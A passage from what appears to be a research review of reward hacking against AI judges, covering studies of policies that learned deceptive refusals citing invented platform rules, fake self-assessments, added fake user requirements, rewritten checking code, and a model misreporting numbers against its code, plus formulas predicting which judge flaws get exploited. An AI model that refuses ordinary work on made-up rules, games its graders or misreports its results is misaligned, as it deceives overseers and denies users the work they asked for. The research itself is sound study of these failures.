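The sentence told the model that someone was measuring its behaviour but not what they wanted to see. Fable 5.2 may have inferred that the benchmark would penalize cheating, which would be a belief about a judge's preference. Or the sentence may have reminded it that users don't want it to cheat. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no second version in which the evaluator and the user wanted different things. It shows that the model responded to information about testing, but not that it knew what a judge preferred.

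The result is also preliminary. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative". peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. peralice also described Fable 5.2 as paranoid in the original title, but changed the title after becoming less sure of that description.

Fable 5.2 still cheated in about 10% of attempts across a broader set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. In some of those attempts, it described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that was not designed as a trap. Its low cheating rate may therefore partly reflect skill at recognizing obvious tests.

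*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its behavioural audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the system card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

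## A small policy that learned to deceive stronger judges

In the planted-belief experiments, models read documents about what their judges preferred, but a policy in ordinary training usually gets only scores. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale examined what policies learn from scores alone when the judge is a small model trained to imitate a stronger one. One of their policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests. Its answers earned high scores from its own judge, from the much larger model it imitated, and from GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training.

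### Judges that imitate gpt-oss-120b

The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, scored a large set of answers. Liu and colleagues then used those scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to act as judges.

Some of the judges gave a score immediately, having learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's scores. Others, the reasoning judges, wrote out an analysis before scoring. They first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning on about 164,000 examples, a phase called distillation. They then trained using GRPO, with a reward for agreeing with its scores.

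The researchers then used the judges to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The judges' instructions contained safeguards, because policies in preliminary experiments had tried to manipulate the judge. Markers showed where each answer began and ended, and the judge had to treat an answer as very poor if it was crafted to get a high score.

### Two opposite outcomes

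Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty to the Llama policy's training didn't help either, at any of the four strengths tested.

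With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies again came close to the maximum score, but this time their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had explored long enough to discover an effective strategy. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b still fell, though less than those of policies trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

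Training with the larger reasoning judges produced high scores, but the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge got them with deceptive answers. When a user asked for a short essay on good habits, the policy refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade the task. It added text suggesting that the answer had ended, followed by an assessment that called the refusal correct. It also made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. The researchers read more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

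In its written reasoning about the essay refusal, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was right, said there was no adversarial content and gave the refusal a 9. Liu and colleagues then reworded and restructured the judge's instructions and added rules aimed at this specific pattern. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the manipulation, even though OpenAI had trained it with this kind of attack in mind.

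### Transfer to GPT-4.1

Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge, prompts and scoring method all differed from those used to train the policy. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on 250 creative writing prompts, meaning GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about nine times out of ten.

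The researchers trained a second Llama policy with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The table compares both policies with some well-known models, after an adjustment for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
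| Llama-3.1-8B policy, single-score judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The pairwise policy learned a different way to deceive judges. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, it answered the user's request and then restated the request with extra requirements, which its own answer met and a competing answer would not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, and in this example it marked down the baseline's program for breaking formatting rules that the user had never set.

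The first policy did much worse on the 500 hard prompts, which include difficult programming and maths problems. For these prompts, the benchmark tells GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the two it is given, an instruction missing from the creative writing set. A judge that has just solved a problem may be less likely to accept that a rule forbids solving it. But the tasks and the baseline (o3-mini) also differ, so the results don't isolate the instruction's effect. The instruction gave little protection against the pairwise policy. In the printed example, GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer to the altered request and reproduced the policy's program.

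### What the judge had to learn from

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training to find out what made the difference. For each judge, the table shows how closely it agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with that judge. The rubrics in the second row are lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt.

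| Judge | Training | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's rating of the final policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.82 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Scores and rubrics | 89.72 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.10 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.99 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Distillation and GRPO | 85.94 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Distillation and GRPO | 89.34 | High |

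A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b does not explain the pattern. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the policies trained against it still hacked the reward. The distilled 4B judge and the 8B judge trained only with GRPO had almost identical agreement but opposite outcomes. A fixed set of ordinary answers contains few invented rules or passages of self-praise, so testing a judge on it can't show how the judge will score them. The distilled judges apparently kept scoring like gpt-oss-120b on the strange answers that training produced, and so made the same mistakes.

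Distillation from longer reasoning had a stronger effect. gpt-oss-120b can work at low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports accuracies of 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% at these levels on a 2025 competition mathematics exam. Liu and colleagues distilled 8B judges from each level. The judges' reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement scores were 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34.

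Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training scores sooner but hacked the reward more severely by gpt-oss-120b's standard. The medium-effort judge produced better-rated policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they scored lower than those from the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge was also trained on less data, about 125,000 examples. The medium-effort judge had slightly more data than the high-effort one, so the amount of data can't explain the gap between those two.

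Liu and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort is crucial for training stronger policies, where "stronger" means rated more highly by gpt-oss-120b. Their best-rated Llama policies earned those ratings by deception, so training against a judge that copies its teacher more closely can produce a policy that deceives the teacher too.

### Llama and the two Qwen policies

The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not match the Llama policy's performance on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues give no figures for them and conjecture in one line that the difference comes from the base model, which adds little to the fact that the policies started from different models. All the deceptive answers printed in the study come from Llama policies, so it is unclear whether the Qwen policies found a weaker version of the trick or something else.

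One possible reason is exposure, which is how often a policy produces a kind of answer before training, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) compares exposure with the loopholes that policies go on to exploit. Llama may have refused more requests than the Qwen models before training, but the study does not report this.

Other results make it unlikely that Llama models are simply better at exploiting judges. With the medium-effort judge, the Qwen2.5 policy stood out. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts about their answers to maths problems, and Llama-3.1-8B exploited itself less than Qwen3-4B did. Llama was also the stricter judge of its own work, accepting 13% of its wrong answers before training, while Qwen accepted 65%.

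Chance can also affect the outcome. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, keeping the policy and the judge the same, three runs produced clear reward hacking and two did not. A single successful Llama run and a less successful Qwen run could differ by chance alone.

### Whether other judges share the weakness

Zhou also tested whether exploits learned against one judge work on others. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges that had not been used in training.

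| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

All of the judges accepted more wrong answers, though the increase for Llama was modest. After training, the Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama judges unanimously accepted 255 wrong answers in cases where they had not all accepted the earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted it. The new answers were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, and contained no fake rules or messages to the judge.

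Zhou's explanation is that a judge looking at a finished answer assesses how plausible it seems, and different judges find similar things plausible. Results from Qwen3-4B support this. It accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, but 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the solution.

Exploits of weak judges seem to carry over less to other judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes, then had Llama-3.2-3B judge the wrong answers that had fooled them. A score of 0 means that Llama was fooled no more often than before training, and 1 means that it accepted every wrong answer. Exploits of the 1.5B judge scored 0.05 and −0.18, while those of the 3B and 7B judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The figures for the 7B judge are somewhat unreliable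 because they include correct answers that the scoring program misread.

A Scale AI study is the clearest case of exploits that did not transfer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria but did not influence training.

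With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. This share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the panel's score closely followed the training score, and the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

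So a policy can train directly on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts without learning to deceive it as the Llama policy did. The list of criteria may have helped prevent this, since a refusal would meet few specific medical or scientific requirements. The panel could also have missed some exploitation, because a mistake by the training judge did not count if even one panel member made it too. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of errors was nearly identical. Both gave credit for partly met criteria, for claims that the answer only implied, and for content that was merely on topic. Even when the training judge was stronger, strong judges preferred the original model's answers to the trained policy's when they compared the two without the criteria.

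Transfer therefore depends on whether other judges have the same flaw as the training judge. An earlier study, *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025), found that instructions tuned to raise one judge's scores also raised scores from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, while human ratings barely changed.

The transfer from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-4.1 is a weaker test of how common a flaw is than transfer to another company's model would be, because OpenAI developed both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Arena-Hard also supports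 Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results were more reproducible. Their study does not show whether the Llama policy would have fooled a judge from another developer.

### Inference or a lucky find

The Llama policy might have inferred what strong judges reward, or it might have found by chance a weakness that its judge shared with them. Its answers suggest inference because they seem to be written for an evaluator. A user has no use for an assessment of the answer or a rule invented to fit the request. The strategy also worked after the judge's instructions changed, and on two models that had never scored the policy in training. A trick that relied on one small judge's quirks would probably have failed at least one of these tests. The policy may have learned something general about how language models evaluate text, for example that they accept claims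 about rules they cannot check. This would count as an implicit judge model even if it did not represent any particular judge.

One argument against the policy having inferred judges' preferences is that it received no scores from gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, so it could not have learned how they differed from its own judge. GRPO could also have produced the strategy without the policy understanding judges at all. If a few refusals happened to cite a rule or praise themselves, and scored above their group's average, training would have made such answers more common. Later answers could then have combined these features. Fitting the invented rule to each request takes little more than repeating the request. The slow start and sharp rise also fit this account, because GRPO can reinforce a rare trick only occasionally until it becomes more common. However, the curve would look much the same if the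 policy had worked out the trick after 700 steps.

The distillation results seem to favour an inherited weakness. *Preference Leakage* (2025) offers some indirect support, since it found that preferences can pass between models through training data. Its measure of how much a judge favours a related model averaged 19.3% when the model was trained on data from a descendant of the judge, 8.9% for data from the judge's model family and 2.8% for data from an unrelated family. But a policy that was inferring preferences would also benefit from distillation, because a more faithful copy of gpt-oss-120b gives more information about the original, so both explanations predict that distilled judges will produce policies that fool gpt-oss-120b.

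An inherited weakness and ordinary reinforcement are enough to explain the results, and they require fewer assumptions about what the policy represents. Better evidence that the policy acts on a belief about its judge would have to come from the policy itself. Researchers could adapt the questions Beigi and colleagues put to their coding model and ask the Llama policy at intervals whether a sensible essay or a refusal with an invented rule would score higher, and which is the better answer. They could also tell the trained policy that its new judge knows the platform has no such rule. A policy acting on a belief about its judge would then go back to writing essays.

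## Which flaw in a judge a policy finds first

If ordinary reinforcement produced the Llama policy's deceptive refusals, we should be able to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit without considering what the policy knows about the judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a November 2026 study by Lyu, Zhao and Qin at Columbia University, made such predictions from two numbers measured before training, and they were right in nearly every run where exploitation occurred. This is the strongest evidence so far that a policy can exploit a judge without understanding it.

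*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described a policy whose judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared its maths answers with the correct ones. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. On one set of questions, this judge accepted "Thought process:" as an answer 67% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4.

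Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy against a judge they had fine-tuned to check maths. After about 450 training iterations, the policy began to answer with gibberish or a single symbol such as "{". Before fine-tuning, the original model also accepted many fake answers, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspected their policies were too weak to find the original model's flaws.

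### Exposure

A policy can only learn a trick from its scores if it sometimes writes the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured how often the policy wrote each kind of fake answer before training against the judge (its propensity) and how often the judge accepted it (the false-positive rate). Multiplying their product, exposure, by the number of answers in a training step, N, gives the expected number of rewarded fakes:

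rewarded fakes per step = N × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it claims that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts this 61% of the time. In another 0.5% it claims that the answer follows from well-known theorems, and the judge accepts this 90% of the time. The first trick earns about 3.1 rewards per step and the second about 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first sooner, even though the second fools the judge more often when it is tried.

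Each reward makes a trick more likely, so the trick that is rewarded most often should spread first. If a trick needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads, doubling the rewards it gets per step should halve the time this takes. The study's main runs fit this well. The step at which exploitation started was about 280 divided by the number of rewarded fakes per step. By this formula, exploitation of the first of the two invented tricks would start at about step 90, and of the second at about step 240 if the first had not already displaced it.

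The calculation doesn't include what the policy knows about its judge, so a policy that writes "{" by accident has the same exposure as one that writes it equally often to fool the judge.

### Planting the tricks

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied. Even a judge that accepted every fake would have rewarded one only about once in 36 training steps, so the researchers taught the policy the patterns before training it against a judge.

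Thirteen of the patterns came from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. They included lone symbols, gibberish, claims of correctness and fake system notices. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct solutions, and replaced some of these with the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated each pattern's share of the examples, so that every pattern made up 0.3% in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third.

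This design makes the propensities independent of the judge, because the same three starting policies trained against every judge. A policy wrote one pattern more often than others only because the rotation had given that pattern a higher dose. This is true even of patterns that seem to reflect an understanding of graders, such as a notice ordering the judge to return a positive verdict.

The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies, and easy or hard problems. Another nine used three new judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward. The gold evaluator was a program that compared answers with the answer key. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted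 rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

### Which trick came first

Policies exploited their judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares exposure with each of its two components. The second column shows how often the pattern with the highest value was the first one the policy exploited. The third gives the AUROC for the 24 runs with the original four judges. The AUROC is the probability that an exploited pattern has a higher value than an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

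| Measure taken before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

The AUROC for the false-positive rate is high partly because the judges almost never accepted many of the patterns, which makes those patterns easy to rule out. Choosing among the patterns a judge did accept was harder, and propensity mattered much more there. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

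The results also help explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Their fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it came from accepted it on 13%. With the same three starting policies and hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one. A difference in exposure can therefore produce the pattern Huang and colleagues saw, even when the policy's ability is the same. It may not fully explain their own runs, since they used a different policy and did not measure its propensities.

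The runs behind the twelve correct predictions shared only three starting policies, which weakens the evidence. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies, each with just two planted patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate pointed to the other. They recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

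| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded fakes per step | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

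In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first. The predictions of when exploitation would start were less precise. Exploitation always began within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate, and the ranges were wide (steps 44 to 153 for the first run in the table).

In four other runs, the researchers repeated an earlier run but automatically rejected one pattern, to simulate developers patching that flaw. Exposure correctly predicted what the policy would exploit instead in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In the remaining run, exposure predicted a fake system notice. The judge accepted this notice 30% of the time, barely more often than it accepted the policy's answers in general (26%), so training did little to reinforce it.

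### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

That prediction may have failed because exposure doesn't account for how many other answers earned a reward. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so a reward has more effect when few of the others earned one.

Suppose the judge gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to rejected ones, and accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. The group's average score is q, so an accepted answer is 1 − q above average. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the scores, which for a sample of eight is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The result is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training reinforces the answer:

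advantage of an accepted answer = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If "{" is the only one of the eight answers that the judge accepts, q is 1/8 and its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, including "{", q is 3/4 and the advantage is about 0.54. The same fake answer therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement in the first group.

This matters because judges mostly reject answers to hard problems and accept answers to easy ones. The study counted a problem as hard if the original policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved it five to seven times. Early in training, the three judges that accepted a substantial share of fakes accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of all answers to easy ones. An accepted fake therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems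 as on easy ones.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In seven of the twelve pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. Even patterns that should have earned up to 9.4 rewards per step did not spread on easy problems. The judges accepted the fakes equally often on easy and hard problems.

A reward 2.6 times weaker would slow a pattern's spread, but it can't easily explain why patterns with such high exposure did not spread at all. The better explanation is that rejected fakes lower a pattern's average advantage. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. A trick with a 61% false-positive rate is far above average when the judge accepts 21% of answers, but slightly below average when it accepts 64%. On easy problems, training would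 then discourage the trick even though the judge usually accepts it.

Lyu and colleagues combined this effect with propensity in a second measure:

expected advantage = propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. This measure reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mainly because its values were low for the high-exposure patterns on easy problems. It was not one of the study's main tests. The easy and hard problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast between them.

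An accepted fake has a larger advantage on hard problems than on easy ones, mostly because answers are compared with the group average. Dividing by the standard deviation contributes less to the gap. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest problems, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without the division, an accepted fake would still have an advantage of 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

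The same arithmetic applies to lucky guesses. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculate that the only correct answer in a group of 16 gets 3.87 times as much reinforcement as a correct answer in a group where half are correct. GRPO therefore amplifies rare successes on hard problems, whether the policy worked out the answer or guessed it.

### Why a different trick can take over later

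Exposure predicts which trick a policy will exploit first, but not which one it will end up using. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The replacement patterns had started with only 0.9 to 1.5 rewarded fakes per step.

This happens because the first trick to spread raises the average score. At the start, most answers are ordinary attempts at hard problems, which the judge usually rejects, so both invented tricks score above average. The one with the 61% false-positive rate spreads first because the policy writes it more often. Once it fills nearly every group, the judge accepts about 61% of answers, and that trick is no better than average. The trick with the 90% false-positive rate still scores above average, so training now favours it.

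*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the general process with replicator equations, which biologists use to model natural selection. If pᵢ is the share of answers of one kind, fᵢ their average advantage and f̄ the average across all answers, then:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

A kind of answer therefore spreads if it scores above the current average. The share pᵢ also appears in the formula, so a kind of answer that has disappeared cannot return, however well it would score. This happened in another run with two planted patterns, where the policy stopped writing the pattern that the judge accepted more often and kept the first trick until the end.

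Lyu and colleagues saw a second trick emerge in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Competition between habits produces the same sequence if the better trick survives long enough, so the sequence doesn't show that these policies studied the judge to find a better exploit.

### Flaws that nobody planted

The study covers 14 known tricks and one small policy, trained for 300 steps on maths problems where the judge had the correct answer. In the main runs, fake answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would likely include by accident. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The results therefore show which habit reinforcement selects when several are available, but not how such habits arise.

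Small amounts of cheating in training data are one plausible source of a model's tendency to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and access to the file that checked the solutions. Without any examples of cheating, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. Several of these models went on to cheat, two of them on more than 80% of puzzles at their peak.

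The examples may also have determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the checking code so that the check always passed, as o4-mini sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that which flaws a policy exploits depends on what it is already inclined to try.

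Policies can also exploit habits from their ordinary training. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports 16 training runs, one of which went wrong. The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered factual questions and received rewards from GPT-4o. Around step 400, its scores on a separate set of questions began to rise steeply. In a sample of 150 answers, GPT-4o marked 31.3% as correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The policy had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context.

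Such formatting is probably much more common in a policy's normal answers than a lone "{". In Su's other runs, up to 22% of answers to one set of questions had headings. When Su added structure to answers from other versions of Qwen3-4B without changing their content, GPT-4o accepted 7 to 13 percentage points more of them. A common habit with a modest effect on the judge could have a higher exposure than a rare trick that nearly always works. But Su did not measure exposure before training, and it is unclear why only one run went wrong. The exploit that Su observed and the one that Huang and colleagues observed both began after step 300, by which time the Columbia runs had ended.

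Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a similar prediction on naturally occurring flaws in the programming tests used as the reward. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and counted how many passed these tests but failed a much larger set. This count depends on both how often the model writes faulty programs and how often the tests accept them, so it measures exposure directly. It closely predicted which tasks would reward the most faulty programs during training (rank correlation 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical ordering).

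But over 400 training steps, the faulty programs' share of answers stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third, probably because each error worked on only one task, whereas "{" can fool a judge on any problem. Exposure can show where a reward will go wrong, but exploitation grows only if the same trick works on many problems. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single habit to reinforce.

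A habit's frequency at the start of training can also be misleading if training changes that frequency for other reasons. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for one chosen feature to a judge's scores and trained Qwen3-4B on the modified scores. In instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116, for a special format at step 301, and for self-praise at step 478.

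The order matched how strongly each feature was associated with success at the task early in training. Successful answers were slightly more likely than unsuccessful ones to contain the favoured words, and much less likely to contain self-praise. Training for quality may therefore have increased the use of the favoured words and reduced self-praise before the bonus had much effect. This could not happen with the Columbia patterns, because they replace the solution and so never appear in a correct answer. The study can't show that the link with quality caused the difference, because it has only six cases of exploitation and no separate figures for how common each feature was.

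### Policies that can reason about their judge

A policy that understands its judge still has to write a trick before the judge can reward it, so exposure still matters, but the policy's propensity to write each trick could change. The Columbia policy wrote each trick about as often as its fine-tuning had taught it to, whichever judge it faced. A policy that can work out what its judge accepts could choose the most effective trick from the start, or write one that never appeared in its training data. Its propensity would then depend on the judge, and a measurement taken before the policy learned about the judge would be too low.

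Reasoning may matter less for early exploits than for later ones. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes fine-tuning the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on programs that exploited flawed tests. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of its exploits on new tasks followed reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at a later checkpoint. The exploits appeared to shift from accidental to deliberate. More complicated exploits also tended to appear later, perhaps because a model is unlikely to produce them by accident. But the model learned from examples instead of rewards, and its prompts contained hints about the flaws, so a policy trained with reinforcement learning might develop differently.

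Beigi and colleagues' coding model is the main evidence that understanding can come before hacking, since it could predict the flawed tests' verdicts and explain their loopholes long before it hacked regularly. This understanding also helped to forecast later hacking. Some checkpoints showed a good understanding of the loopholes but hacked in fewer than 5% of answers, and 20 steps later the rate had reached 37%. Checkpoints that showed little understanding but already hacked in 15% to 30% of answers reached only 25%. When the researchers left just one loophole open, reasoning about that loophole increased 12 to 17 steps before its use did.

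This order of events does not show that the knowledge caused the hacking. Early rewards for a few hacks could have increased both the knowledge and the hacking, with the knowledge becoming visible sooner. Beigi and colleagues did not report the exposure of each loophole, which might have forecast the hacking equally well. Lyu and colleagues did not test what their policy knew. An experiment that measured both exposure and knowledge could show whether the policy's knowledge of the judge forecasts hacking better than exposure alone.

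The question matters most for models such as the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied, which sometimes reasoned openly about how to satisfy a grader. Before training, researchers could measure how often such a model uses each trick, once with an accurate description of the judge's flaws in the prompt and once with a false one. If the model used different tricks in the two cases, then the tricks it tries would depend on what it believes about the judge, and counting its existing habits would not be enough to predict which flaw it would exploit first.

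## Whether the judge or the policy sets how far exploitation goes

Exposure can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, but not how far the exploitation will go. According to the capability-gap account, that depends on how strong the policy is compared with the judge, whereas the judge account says it depends on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference matters to developers who keep the same judge while training stronger policies, because only the capability-gap account predicts that exploitation will get worse.

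### Why the two accounts are hard to separate

The main support for the capability-gap account comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They were mainly testing debate, in which a second player criticizes each answer, but they also ran ordinary training for comparison. In the ordinary runs, the policy started slightly worse at maths than the judge and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while its reward kept rising. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, reward hacking began sooner.

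*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses a similar idea as a formula in which the chance of successful oversight depends only on the difference between the overseer's rating and that of the model it oversees.

However, weakening the judge both widens the gap between judge and policy and makes the judge err more often, so both accounts predict the DeepMind result. Varying only the policy can't distinguish the accounts either, because it doesn't show what a better judge would do if the gap stayed the same.

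Suppose we could rate policies and judges on a single scale of ability. A policy rated 3 with a judge rated 5 has the same gap as a policy rated 5 with a judge rated 7. The capability-gap account predicts equal exploitation in the two cases, while the judge account predicts less in the second. Such comparisons require a crossed design, in which researchers train several policies against several judges in different combinations.

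### Two policies and eight judges

Wang ran a crossed experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families, and all but one were at least as large as the policy. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on the probability the judge gave "Yes" relative to "No". Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with two to four runs of each.

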